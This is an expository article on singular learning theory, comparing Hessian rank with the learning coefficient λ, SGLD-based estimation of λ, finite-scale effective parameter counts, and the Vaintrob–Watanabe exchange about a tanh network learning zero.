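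Ablation usually moves the weights in a straight line, so it can leave a curved valley and raise the loss. At a = 2, b = 0.5 in the bent valley, the network computes the same function as at a = b = 1, and the flat eigenvector is proportional to (2, −0.5). Removing the part of the weights that lies along this vector, as if it were unused, leaves a at about 0.24 and b at about 0.94, and the loss rises from 0 to 0.61. The quadratic approximation predicts no change, so it fails here even though the minimum is minimally singular.

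Large steps can make the quadratic approximation inaccurate even where no eigenvalue is zero. Starting from a = b = 1 in the bent valley, setting both weights to zero raises the loss by 1, while the approximation predicts 4. If both weights shrink by s, the exact loss is 4s² − 4s³ + s⁴, and at s = 1 the cubic and quartic terms matter as much as the quadratic one. Setting only one weight to zero also raises the loss by 1, and the approximation predicts this exactly, so accuracy on single ablations does not guarantee accuracy on joint ones. The same error occurs without degeneracy if a single weight w replaces both weights, giving the loss (1 − w²)². The minimum at w = 1 has curvature 8, but removing w still raises the loss by 1 when the approximation predicts 4. The learning coefficient cannot correct this error, because it describes the loss in the limit of small changes.

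The same gap between small changes and ablations exists in real networks. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) checked the quadratic approximation in the language model Pythia-1B, using random changes that almost preserved its predictions. They allowed no weight matrix or other group of weights to move by more than half its typical size. To ablate a component, they set its output weights to zero, which moves those weights by their full size. A good quadratic fit for the random changes is therefore not direct evidence about ablations.

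## Counting constraints with the learning coefficient

The rank of the Hessian counts each direction as either constrained or unconstrained. For the loss x² + y⁴, it counts x but not y, even though the loss also rises along y. The learning coefficient, λ, counts y as a partial constraint. It measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the loss cutoff approaches the minimum.

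### Volume near a minimum

Take a small ball around a minimum θ*, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in it whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. Lau and colleagues define λ through the form this volume takes for small ε:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here c is a constant, λ is a rational number, and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. If m is 1, the formula has no logarithm. This λ is the local learning coefficient, because it describes only the region near one minimum. The global learning coefficient is the smallest local value among all the best solutions.

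For a single parameter, the volume is the width of an interval. The condition x² < ε confines x to an interval of width 2√ε, so a quadratic direction contributes 1/2 to λ. The condition y⁴ < ε confines y to an interval of width 2ε^(1/4), so a quartic direction contributes 1/4. A free direction contributes 0, because its width does not depend on ε.

These contributions add if the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters. For example, the region where x² + y⁴ is below ε contains the rectangle where both terms are below ε/2 and lies inside the rectangle where both are below ε. Both rectangles have areas proportional to ε^(1/2) · ε^(1/4), so the region's volume scales the same way and λ = 3/4. If all d parameters have positive curvature, λ = d/2. The sizes of the curvatures affect only the constant c, so a very shallow quadratic direction adds 1/2 to λ, the same as a steep one.

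In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) interpret λ as an amount of information. When m is 1, halving a small ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify a parameter setting to the new tolerance. For a bowl with two parameters this is one bit, and for x² + y⁴ it is three quarters of a bit.

The learning coefficient λ depends on how a model implements a function as well as on how complicated the function is. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the correct function is f₁, the best weight is 1 and λ is 1/2. If it is f₂, the best weight is 0, the squared error rises as w¹⁶, and λ is 1/16, so by this measure the lookup table is simpler for this model.

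### The crossing and its logarithm

The contributions of single directions do not determine λ for the loss (ab)², because each weight is free on its own but the two constrain each other. The volume has to come from a direct calculation. In the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the condition (ab)² < ε means |ab| < √ε, and the area that satisfies it is

V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε).

So λ is 1/2 and m is 2, although the Hessian at the origin is zero. At ε = 0.0001 the area is about 0.22, compared with 0.04 for the loss x² in the same square.

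The logarithm comes from the shape of the arms. At distance a from the centre, the width of an arm of the cross is proportional to √ε/a. The stretch from 0.01 to 0.1 is a tenth as long as the stretch from 0.1 to 1 but ten times as wide on average, so the two have the same area. Each time ε falls by a factor of 100, the arms gain one more such stretch near the centre, so the number of stretches grows as log(1/ε).

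In *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, Shaowei Lin (2010) proves rules that give the same answer without an integral. Suppose two sums of squares have no parameters in common. If the loss is their sum, its λ is the sum of their λ values. If the loss is their product, its λ is the smaller of the two, and if they are equal, the multiplicities add. For example, a² and b² each have λ = 1/2 and m = 1, so a²b² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Since b⁴ has a smaller λ than a², a²b⁴ has the same values as b⁴, λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

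| Loss and minimum | V(ε) shrinks as | λ | m | 2λ | Hessian rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² at (0, 0) | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ at (0, 0) | ε^(3/4) | 3/4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (ab)² at (0, 0) | ε^(1/2) · log 1/ε | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (1 − ab)² at (1, 1) | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For more complicated losses, the general method is to find coordinates in which the loss becomes a product of powers. Polar coordinates do this for x² + y², which becomes r². The area element becomes r dr dφ, so the area with r² < ε is proportional to ε, and λ is 1. Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for any analytic loss, meaning one that equals a convergent power series near each point. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) say that finding such coordinates is the only known way to compute λ exactly, and that it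 is intractable in general. They test estimates of λ on deep linear networks, where a special formula gives the exact values.

### The free energy

The statistician Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, introduced λ to describe Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one parameter setting. It starts with a prior φ(θ), a distribution over settings, and reweights each setting by the probability it gives to the n training examples. If Lₙ(θ) is the average over the examples of minus the log-probability, the total weight and the free energy are

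Z = ∫ exp(−nLₙ(θ)) φ(θ) dθ and F = −log Z.

A low free energy means that the model as a whole gave the data a high probability. Watanabe proved that, for large n,

F = nLₙ(θ₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded,

where θ₀ is a best setting.

The volume formula makes this plausible. A setting contributes substantially to Z only if its loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, since a larger excess makes the exponential tiny. The volume of such settings is V(1/n), roughly n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), and its negative logarithm gives the two middle terms. If the minimum is unique and the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, λ is d/2 and m is 1, so the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models that adds a penalty of ½ log n per parameter. In a degenerate model, the leading penalty is λ log n instead of (d/2) log n.

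Lau and colleagues apply the formula to the region around one minimum, which lets us compare minima. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another, but a λ lower by 10. With 10,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 units to its free energy and the lower λ subtracts about 92, so the learner puts more weight on the less accurate solution. With a million examples, the higher loss adds 1,000 and the lower λ subtracts about 138, so the learner puts more weight on the more accurate one. The preference switches at about 117,000 examples, ignoring the bounded terms.

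Watanabe also showed that λ governs prediction on new data. According to Furman and Lau, the expected loss of Bayesian predictions exceeds the minimum by about λ/n. These predictions average over a weighted collection of parameter settings, but gradient descent produces a single setting, and Lau and colleagues only suspect that λ affects which solutions it finds. Because λ is defined by volume, it can describe a trained network whether or not the training was Bayesian.

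### Bounds from the rank

The Hessian's rank r never overcounts. Muta and Imaizumi prove that, at any local minimum of an analytic loss,

r ≤ 2λ.

They work with integrals of powers of the loss, but the argument is easy to follow with volumes:

1. By the splitting lemma, smooth coordinates exist in which the loss above its minimum is u₁² + … + uᵣ² + R(v), where R is never negative. The change of coordinates stretches volumes by factors that stay between two positive constants, so it does not affect λ.
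2. Since R cannot be negative, the loss is at least u₁² + … + uᵣ². Every setting with loss below ε therefore also satisfies u₁² + … + uᵣ² < ε.
3. The volume of the settings that satisfy this second condition is proportional to ε^(r/2). So V(ε) is at most a constant times ε^(r/2), which requires λ to be at least r/2.

By the rule for sums, the r squares contribute r/2 to λ and R contributes the rest. If R is zero throughout a neighbourhood of the minimum, the minimum is minimally singular and 2λ equals r. For an analytic loss, any other R makes 2λ greater than r.

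There is also a limit to how much R can add. It has no terms below third order, and its cubic terms must vanish too, since a cubic term changes sign when v does and would make R negative on one side. So R rises no faster than a constant times the fourth power of the distance, and each of the d − r remaining directions adds at most 1/4. With d parameters in all,

λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4 = (d + r)/4.

Shaowei Lin proved a general form of this bound. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* sharpens it for polynomial networks without unused units by excluding directions that come from symmetries from d.

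The first bound holds with equality for x² and the bent valley (1 − ab)², and the second for x² + y⁴ and the crossing. For a network with a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 100,000, the bounds allow 2λ to be anywhere from 100,000 to 550,000. Narrowing this range requires some knowledge of the higher-order terms.

### One function, three counts

Muta and Imaizumi's linear network with a spare hidden unit shows both agreement and a gap, and it is small enough that the constraints can be counted by hand. Its weights form a 2 × 3 matrix V, which reads the inputs, and a 10 × 2 matrix U, which writes to the outputs. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression because the product UV is a 10 × 3 matrix with rank at most 2. The target matrix has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the working unit reads the first input and writes to the first output.

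For squared error at an exact solution, the rank of the Hessian is the number of independent first-order changes to UV that small weight changes can produce. Here we can count these tangent directions as matrix entries. Changing U can alter a column of UV if some hidden unit reads the corresponding input, and changing V can alter a row if some hidden unit writes to the corresponding output.

In the first setting, the spare unit reads nothing but writes to the second output. Only the first input is in use, so changing U can alter one column, which has 10 entries. Two outputs are in use, so changing V can alter two rows, with 6 entries. Two entries lie in both the column and the rows, which leaves 10 + 6 − 2 = 14. The same count for the other settings gives:

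| Spare unit | Entries U can change | Entries V can change | Overlap | Hessian rank | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing, writes to output 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Reads input 2, writes nothing | 20 | 3 | 2 | 21 | 21 |
| Reads nothing, writes nothing | 10 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 14 |

In the third setting the Hessian undercounts by 2. First-order changes reach the first column and the first row of the product, but none of the 18 entries outside them, which connect the last two inputs to the last nine outputs. Those entries change only if the spare unit starts both to read and to write. Write q for its two weights from those inputs and p for its nine weights to those outputs. After a smooth change of coordinates, the loss behaves like

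s₁² + … + s₁₂² + |p|²|q|²,

where |p|² and |q|² are sums of nine and two squares.

This accounts for 12 + 9 + 2 = 23 of the 26 parameters. The other three are free because of symmetries. One symmetry rescales the working unit's incoming weights against its outgoing ones, and two others mix the two units. Separately, |p|² has λ = 9/2 and |q|² has λ = 1. Their product takes the smaller value, so it adds 2 to 2λ. This brings 2λ to 14, well below the upper bound of (26 + 12)/2 = 19.

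λ takes the smaller value because the solution set has two branches here. The product |p|²|q|² is zero if q is zero, which fixes two numbers and leaves p free, or if p is zero, which fixes nine. Most of the nearly optimal volume lies along the first branch, which contains settings like the first one in the table, so 2λ is 14 at both settings. The second branch has too little volume to affect the count, so its existence cannot be inferred from λ.

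Networks with the same outputs can also have different values of λ. The Hessian gives the correct number of constraints at the first two settings, but 2λ is 14 at the first and 21 at the second. With 10,000 examples, a Bayesian learner would give the region around the second setting roughly 10⁻¹⁴ of the weight of the first, apart from constant factors. A target that needs both hidden units would have 2λ = 20 + 6 − 4 = 22 at every exact solution. In this example, λ is lower when part of the network is idle, by an amount that depends on how that part is idle.

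### Estimating λ by sampling

For a network whose λ nobody can calculate, the usual approach is to sample parameters near the trained ones and measure how much higher their loss is. Suppose that samples have a probability density proportional to exp(−nβL(θ)), where β is called the inverse temperature. A larger nβ keeps the samples closer to the minimum. For the loss x², the average of x² under this density is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For y⁴ the same steps give 1/4, and a free direction gives 0. These are the contributions to λ found from the volume. The estimator is therefore

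λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at θ*).

In practice, the training loss Lₙ replaces L. Watanabe proved that with β = 1/log n, this kind of estimate is correct on average as n grows, if the samples are accurate.

The hard part is to draw the samples. Lau and colleagues' original 2023 version of the method used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from θ*, each step changes the parameters by

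−(η/2) · [nβ ∇L_batch(θ) + γ(θ − θ*)] + noise of variance η,

where η is the step size and L_batch is the loss on a random batch of examples. The gradient pushes towards lower loss, the noise pushes away from it, and the term with γ pulls the parameters back towards θ* so that they do not wander off to another minimum.

In early tests on a small ReLU network with 100 to 100,000 examples, Furman and Lau found that SGLD's estimates agreed closely with those from a slower standard sampler that uses the whole dataset at each step. On deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, the estimates matched the theoretical values, but those values were for the most degenerate solutions. The samples came from around randomly chosen solutions, for which the theory gave only a lower bound.

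Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by constructing solutions whose own λ they could calculate. They compared five samplers on networks with up to 100 million parameters. For all but the most degenerate solutions, the exact calculation limited them to about 10,000 parameters. The best sampler was SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which adjusts each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. It gave accurate results over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD and more often ranked networks correctly by λ. Ranking matters because many applications rely on changes in λ, for example during training, rather than on its absolute value.

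Muta and Imaizumi suggest using estimates of the learning coefficient λ to interpret the Hessian. In networks with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the eigenvalues fell off gradually, so the rank was unclear. The estimate of 2λ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large eigenvalues, so it could help decide which ones to treat as zero. In ReLU networks, where the loss has kinks and their theorem does not apply, the results did not clearly support the bound.

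### Where estimates go wrong

The most obvious failures come from too large a step size, which can make the parameters diverge and the calculation overflow. Degeneracy makes this more likely, because the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, whose gradient grows very fast far from the minimum. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume that gradients grow at most in proportion to distance, so they do not cover these networks. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's tests on the most degenerate solutions, plain SGLD had an average error near zero only at step sizes where a substantial share of runs diverged.

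Sampling failures may be worse when they are harder to notice. When Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated λ for single attention heads in a small language model, the RMSProp version of SGLD failed conspicuously at large step sizes, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without warning. They had no correct value to compare with, so they could only test which sampler was more consistent. The samplers are also biased even when they run smoothly. On deep linear networks, plain SGLD underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions, while the RMSProp version overestimated it at more typical ones.

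Sampling for too short a time also biases the estimate downwards, since the first samples are still close to θ*. As a precaution, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used eight independent runs of 4,000 steps for each estimate and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each run. It set the step size and nβ after a sweep over many combinations and a visual check of how the loss changed during sampling. If θ* is not a minimum, sampling may reach points with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative.

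The pull towards θ* can distort the count as well. For a direction with curvature h, it reduces the contribution from 1/2 to

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ).

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* used nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01. At these values, a quadratic direction with a curvature of about 0.0003 contributes 1/4, the same as a quartic direction would without the pull. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the estimator recovers the true λ under suitable conditions on γ.

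Researchers often don't use the inverse temperature from Watanabe's theorem, β = 1/log n. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that they choose other values because SGLD behaves better with them. With a million examples, the theorem's β makes nβ about 72,000, and if λ is 60, the samples have an average loss about 0.0008 above the minimum. With nβ = 30 and the same λ, their average loss would be 2 above the minimum, where the loss may no longer resemble its limiting form near θ*.

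## Why the answer depends on the scale of loss

Each choice of nβ therefore sets the height above the minimum at which the loss is measured. The definition of λ avoids this choice by taking ε to zero, which is a strange limit for a trained network. Training stops after a finite number of steps and leaves noise in the weights, and computers store the weights with limited precision. A direction with a curvature of 10⁻¹² counts as fully constrained in this limit, even though moving along it hardly affects the outputs.

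Ege Erdil (2023) argued in *My impression of singular learning theory* that developers keep storing weights with fewer digits, which would be a problem if networks relied on properties that exist only for exact real numbers. He preferred to count parameter settings on a grid of fixed spacing. A commenter replied that such a count depends on details of the computer's arithmetic and is harder to calculate than a volume. Both may be right, since the limit can be the easiest case to calculate even if no real network reaches the scale it describes.

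### The behavioural loss

Bushnaq and colleagues change singular learning theory in several ways before applying it to interpretability. The first is to replace the training loss with the behavioural loss, which compares a changed network with the original one on the n inputs of a dataset:

L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σ ‖f(x, θ) − f(x, θ*)‖².

Some changes raise the behavioural loss but leave the training loss the same. Suppose a network with one parameter θ predicts cos θ on one example and sin θ on another, and both correct answers are 0. The squared errors add up to 1 for every θ, so the training loss is constant and λ is 0. But the predictions change with θ. The behavioural loss relative to θ = 0 is 1 − cos θ, which is about θ²/2 for small θ, so its λ is 1/2.

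Any setting with zero behavioural loss has the same training loss as the original network, but the reverse need not hold. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that λ for the behavioural loss is at least as large as λ for the training loss.

### The learning coefficient at a finite scale

The behavioural loss does not deal with noise. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a transformer trained on modular addition, whose loss improves if one removes certain parts. If two such networks behave identically once those parts are gone, they would like to say that the two already computed the same function up to noise. They therefore leave out the limit and define the learning coefficient at a chosen ε:

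λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε).

This is the slope of log V plotted against log ε. If V is proportional to ε^(3/4), the slope is 3/4 at every scale, and for any loss the slope approaches the ordinary λ as ε goes to zero. Twice this number, calculated for the behavioural loss, is the effective parameter count:

N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε).

Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description of the network with no redundant parameters would need N_eff(ε) parameters to capture its behaviour up to noise of size ε.

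Their example of how the count can change is a single weight w with the loss

L(w) = c²w² + w⁴,

where c is small. The two terms are equal when c²w² = w⁴, that is, at w = c, where each is c⁴. The crossover therefore lies near ε = c⁴. For ε far below that, the quadratic term dominates, w can move a distance of √ε/c either way, and λ(ε) is 1/2. For ε far above it, the quartic term dominates, w can move ε^(1/4), and λ(ε) is 1/4. In between, if w is the distance at which the loss reaches ε,

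λ(ε) = (w² + c²) / (4w² + 2c²).

With c = 0.1, the crossover is near 0.0001:

| ε | Distance w can move | λ(ε) | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.010 | 0.495 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.362 | 0.72 |
| 0.0002 | 0.100 | 0.333 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.308 | 0.262 | 0.52 |

The paper gives the threshold as c^(1/4), which would be about 0.56. This must be a mistake, because at a loss of 0.56 the quartic term is about 75 times the quadratic term.

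The second derivative at the minimum is 2c² = 0.02, so the Hessian's rank is 1 whatever ε is. As ε approaches 0, the effective parameter count approaches 2λ, which the rank never exceeds, so in that limit the rank can undercount the effective parameters but not overcount them. At a finite ε it can do either. Here, at ε = 0.01, the effective parameter count is 0.52, so the rank overcounts.

A quadratic direction contributes nothing to λ(ε) at large enough ε if its parameter has a limited range. If the loss is ½hw² and w lies between −1 and 1, the loss is at most h/2. The direction then contributes 1/2 to λ(ε) when ε is below h/2 and nothing when ε is above it. In a network with many such directions, the effective parameter count is roughly the number of eigenvalues larger than 2ε.

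*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, describes a smoother version of this count called the effective dimension. An eigenvalue h contributes h/(h + μ), which is close to 1 if h is far above the chosen scale μ and close to 0 if far below. The pull towards θ* in SGLD has the same effect, with μ = γ/(nβ). If the eigenvalues fall off as a power law, the effective dimension keeps growing as μ shrinks, so no value of μ is a natural cutoff.

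### Choosing the scale

Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of ε an open problem and suggest letting it depend on the question. For example, if someone trains several networks on the same task from different random starting points, a sensible ε might be about the size of the variation between them.

Another candidate, from Bayesian statistics, is an ε of about 1/n for n training examples. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains this scale in terms of storage. In a model without degeneracy, recording each parameter to a precision of about 1/√n is enough, and the resulting error changes the predictions by a divergence of about 1/n. But this choice of ε depends only on the amount of data. For a language model trained on a trillion words, ε would be about 10⁻¹², which is probably much finer than anyone needs to explain the model's behaviour. The choice also comes from a theory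 of Bayesian learners, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists as an open question whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

Anyone who estimates λ by sampling sets the scale by choosing nβ. For the loss c²w² + w⁴ with c = 0.1, perfect sampling gives an estimate of 0.26 at nβ = 30 and 0.44 at nβ = 72,000. Both estimates are correct because they describe the same weight at different scales.

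### A network that learns zero

These examples still leave open how far a realistic scale is from the limit. Dmitry Vaintrob (2026), in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, argued that the distance can be enormous, even in a case that suits singular learning theory well. His network has one input, one output and 128 hidden units:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x).

A tanh network with 256 weights must output zero for every input, and the inputs follow a normal distribution. When all the weights are zero, the network does this exactly, and every second derivative of the loss is also zero. The theorems about λ apply because tanh is analytic.

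Vaintrob put λ at 64. If all the outgoing weights a are zero, the 128 incoming weights b are free, so there are at most 128 constraints and λ is at most 64. He assumed that the point where all the weights are zero was no more degenerate than this. That turned out to be wrong, but the rest of his argument does not use the number:

1. Since the target is zero, the loss is the average of f(x)² over the inputs. Write f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family with one polynomial of each degree k, scaled so that each has an average square of 1 and the product of any two averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. The loss is then the sum of the squared coefficients, c₁² + c₂² + c₃² and so on. Vaintrob calls the terms modes, as in the physics of vibrations.
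2. Because tanh is an odd function, only the odd modes appear, and they shrink fast. For incoming weights between −1 and 1, c_k² falls roughly as e^(−π√k). The rate depends on how far from the real line tanh first becomes infinite when x can be a complex number, which is π/2. By this rule c_k² is about 10⁻⁷ at k = 25 and about 10⁻¹⁴ at k = 101.
3. With n examples, a contribution to the loss much smaller than 1/n makes no difference. Only the modes up to about k = (log n/π)² matter, and half of those are odd.
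4. Each mode that matters imposes at most one constraint, and so adds at most 1/2 to the learning coefficient. At the scale ε = 1/n, therefore,

λ(1/n) ≤ about ¼ (log n/π)².

With a million examples, the ceiling is about 5. A value of 64 would need 128 odd modes, the last with k = 255, and by the same rule about 6 × 10²¹ examples. These figures ignore constant factors, but they support Vaintrob's description of the amount of data as astronomical.

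The argument gives only an upper limit. Vaintrob guessed that the actual value grows in proportion to this limit, as the square of log n. The free energy would then grow as the cube of log n, whereas in Watanabe's formula it is proportional to log n. Vaintrob tested the guess by sampling parameters at a range of inverse temperatures, and the estimates of λ grew quadratically, as the guess predicted. He warned that sampling so close to a minimum is unreliable and that the measurement could be flawed. He also extended the curve to a plateau at 64, which cannot be right given the true value of λ.

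### The true coefficient

Watanabe emailed Vaintrob to say that 64 was far too high. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, gives the exact formula for a tanh network with one input, one output and H hidden units that learns zero. If s is the square root of H rounded down,

λ = (H + s² + s) / (4s + 2).

For 128 hidden units, s is 11 and λ is 260/46, or about 5.65.

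Small incoming weights satisfy many constraints at once. Expanding tanh in powers of x gives the network's output as a sum of terms in x, x³, x⁵ and so on, and each coefficient has to be close to zero. The coefficient of x³, for example, is proportional to the sum of a·b³ over all neurons, where b is a neuron's incoming weight and a is its outgoing weight. When the incoming weights are small, the high powers of b are tiny, so the coefficients of the high-power terms are close to zero whatever the outgoing weights are. The trade-off is that keeping 128 weights small restricts the network to a smaller volume of parameter space.

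*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) turns the trade-off into a counting rule. The rule starts with the number of incoming weights, here 128, and subtracts each constraint's power of b, smallest first: 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first eleven powers add up to 121. The remaining 7 covers 7/23 of the twelfth constraint, whose power is 23. The number of constraints covered, including the fraction, is 2λ, so 2λ = 11 + 7/23, or about 11.3. In general the rule gives only an upper bound, but for networks with one input it agrees with the known values. It also explains why λ grows only as the square root of the width, since the first s odd numbers add up to s².

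The figure of 64 is still correct at other solutions of the same problem:

| Outgoing weights | Incoming weights | Hessian rank | 2λ | Ceiling on the effective parameter count at ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all zero | none zero, all of different sizes | 128 | 128 | about 10 |
| all zero | all zero | 0 | 11.3 | about 10 |

The first row has 128 positive eigenvalues, but most are too small to detect with any realistic dataset. In the second row, every eigenvalue is zero. For practical purposes, the rank is far too high in the first row and far too low in the second. Yet the first minimum is minimally singular, so its rank equals 2λ exactly, and the rank is too high only because the scale is finite.

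Where Hessian curvature fails to describe a minimum, the exact singularity may not be the right description either. Vaintrob calls singularities "hard" geometry and the finite widths of a valley "soft" geometry. Soft widths may come from small Hessian eigenvalues, or from higher-order terms where the Hessian is zero. He values estimates of λ from sampling and does not want to return to explaining networks by their Hessian eigenvalues. He objects to researchers attributing these estimates to a singularity, when the estimates measure volume at some finite scale.

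### How much of the objection survives

The correction greatly reduces the estimated amount of data needed. A λ of 5.65 needs only twelve odd modes, the last with k = 23, which by the decay rule become visible at a few million examples. The true requirement may be higher, since the network might not be able to adjust all twelve modes independently. But the mode argument no longer shows that the limit is unreachable for a network with 128 hidden units.

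A wider network with 10,000 hidden units has a λ of 50, which requires 100 odd modes and roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ examples. The exponent grows only as the fourth root of the width, so Vaintrob overstated the requirement when he originally described it as roughly exponential in the size of the model. He replied to the correction that the fundamental issue remains, which seems fair.

Watanabe concludes instead that singularities matter even in wide networks. His paper compares training all the weights with training only the outgoing ones, with the incoming ones fixed at random values. For the network with 128 hidden units, the expected excess loss on new data is about 5.65/n in the first case and 64/n in the second. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, it is at most about 13,737/n in the first case and 500,000/n in the second. Training all the weights gives a smaller error even though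 it involves more parameters, because training the incoming weights introduces singularities.

These are again results for large n, and a step in Watanabe's own proof shows what happens before the limit. With one output and fixed incoming weights, the excess loss is approximately

½ Σ ν/(nν + 1),

where the ν are the eigenvalues of the matrix of average products of the hidden units' outputs. An eigenvalue contributes its full 1/(2n) only if n is well above 1/ν. In the network with one input, the eigenvalues shrink at least as fast as the modes, so the figure of 64/n also takes an astronomical amount of data to come true. At a million examples, both ways of training have about the same ceiling of 5/n. The example with 100 inputs is probably less affected. It has 171,700 different cubic terms, so the hidden units can differ in many ways without using high powers, and the eigenvalues need not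 be so small.

Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student in singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne, was the post's main public critic. After pointing out the mistake about λ, Gerraty questioned whether the argument extends to other networks, as Vaintrob had said it would for any analytic activation function. Without tanh, the network is linear and outputs x times the sum of all the a·b. That sum is the only constraint, so λ is 1/2 for any number of hidden units, and the data needed to see it need not grow exponentially with width. Gerraty cited similar results for some networks with softmax or ReLU functions. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks, which the post had already listed as a case where exact singularities are useful, and added that λ is also low for activation functions whose Taylor series have few terms.

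Another commenter suggested that *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, by Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet, had already addressed the dependence on scale. Vaintrob disagreed because, in his reading, the paper simplifies the training signal by cutting off parts of the loss, then studies the geometry of what is left in the usual way.

Linear networks have their own scale problem if the target is not exactly simple. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob considers approximating a weight matrix from a trained network by the product of two smaller matrices. The outcome depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along different perpendicular directions. Singular learning theory gives a special prediction if some singular values are exactly zero, and n has to be large enough to distinguish the smallest nonzero one from zero.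 But in real weight matrices, most singular values roughly follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α) for an α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the hundredth is still 16% of the first, and the thousandth is 6%.

Such a list has no gap where the zeros could be separated from the rest. Treating everything below some cutoff as zero gives a singular model, but according to Vaintrob its free energy does not even grow with n at the right rate. He mentions possible ways to rescue the prediction. For example, the important part of learning may involve the singular values that do not follow the power law, or factorising a weight matrix may be a poor model of Bayesian learning in general.

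## Whether trained networks sit where higher-order terms matter

Most of the degenerate minima in these examples exist because someone constructed them. They count against Hessian curvature as a tool for interpretability only if training leads to similar places. Written out in full, the objection has four premises:

1. A trained network is near a minimum of some loss that matters for interpreting it.
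2. The Hessian of that loss has many eigenvalues that are zero or close to zero.
3. Some of the corresponding directions are higher-order and not free.
4. Those higher-order directions carry structure that an interpreter needs.

Most of the dispute is about whether the flat directions are higher-order or free.

### Minima and small eigenvalues

Large networks are often not near a minimum of their training loss. The gradient should shrink towards zero as training approaches a minimum. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) found that it shrank for the language model BERT and for a classifier trained on the small image dataset CIFAR-10. It hardly shrank for GPT-2, although the loss kept falling, and it grew for a classifier trained on the much larger ImageNet.

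Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, can rule out a minimum. When a normalisation layer cancels the overall scale of the weights feeding into it, shrinking those weights lowers the penalty without changing the output, so the gradient cannot vanish unless they are all zero. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves this for any group of weights whose scale does not affect the output.

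The Hessian's eigenvalues can also show that a network is not at a minimum, because at a minimum none of them are negative. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the eigenvalues for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, using short passages from Wikipedia, and found very large negative ones. The paper calls this result only indicative because the model's training data is unknown.

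The behavioural loss avoids the problem because the trained parameters minimise it by construction. However, theories about which minima learning finds are about the training loss. Their conclusions carry over to the behavioural loss when they concern the function that the network computes. For example, a hidden unit with no incoming or outgoing weights makes both losses degenerate.

Many eigenvalues are almost certainly small. For linear networks, *Depth, Not Data* (2026) gives an exact count of the nonzero eigenvalues in the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian. If a network has p inputs and q outputs, and each layer acts in only r directions, there are r(p + q − r) of them. With 3 inputs, 10 outputs and r = 1, this is 12, which is the rank in Muta and Imaizumi's network when the spare unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero.

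The Hessian of a large nonlinear network has too many eigenvalues to compute individually. *HessFormer* (2025) estimated their distribution for models with up to 70 billion parameters and found a large peak around zero. But the method only matches averages of powers of the eigenvalues, and in one run the peak was at about 0.01. The paper does not establish whether the Hessian has low rank or just very many nearly flat directions.

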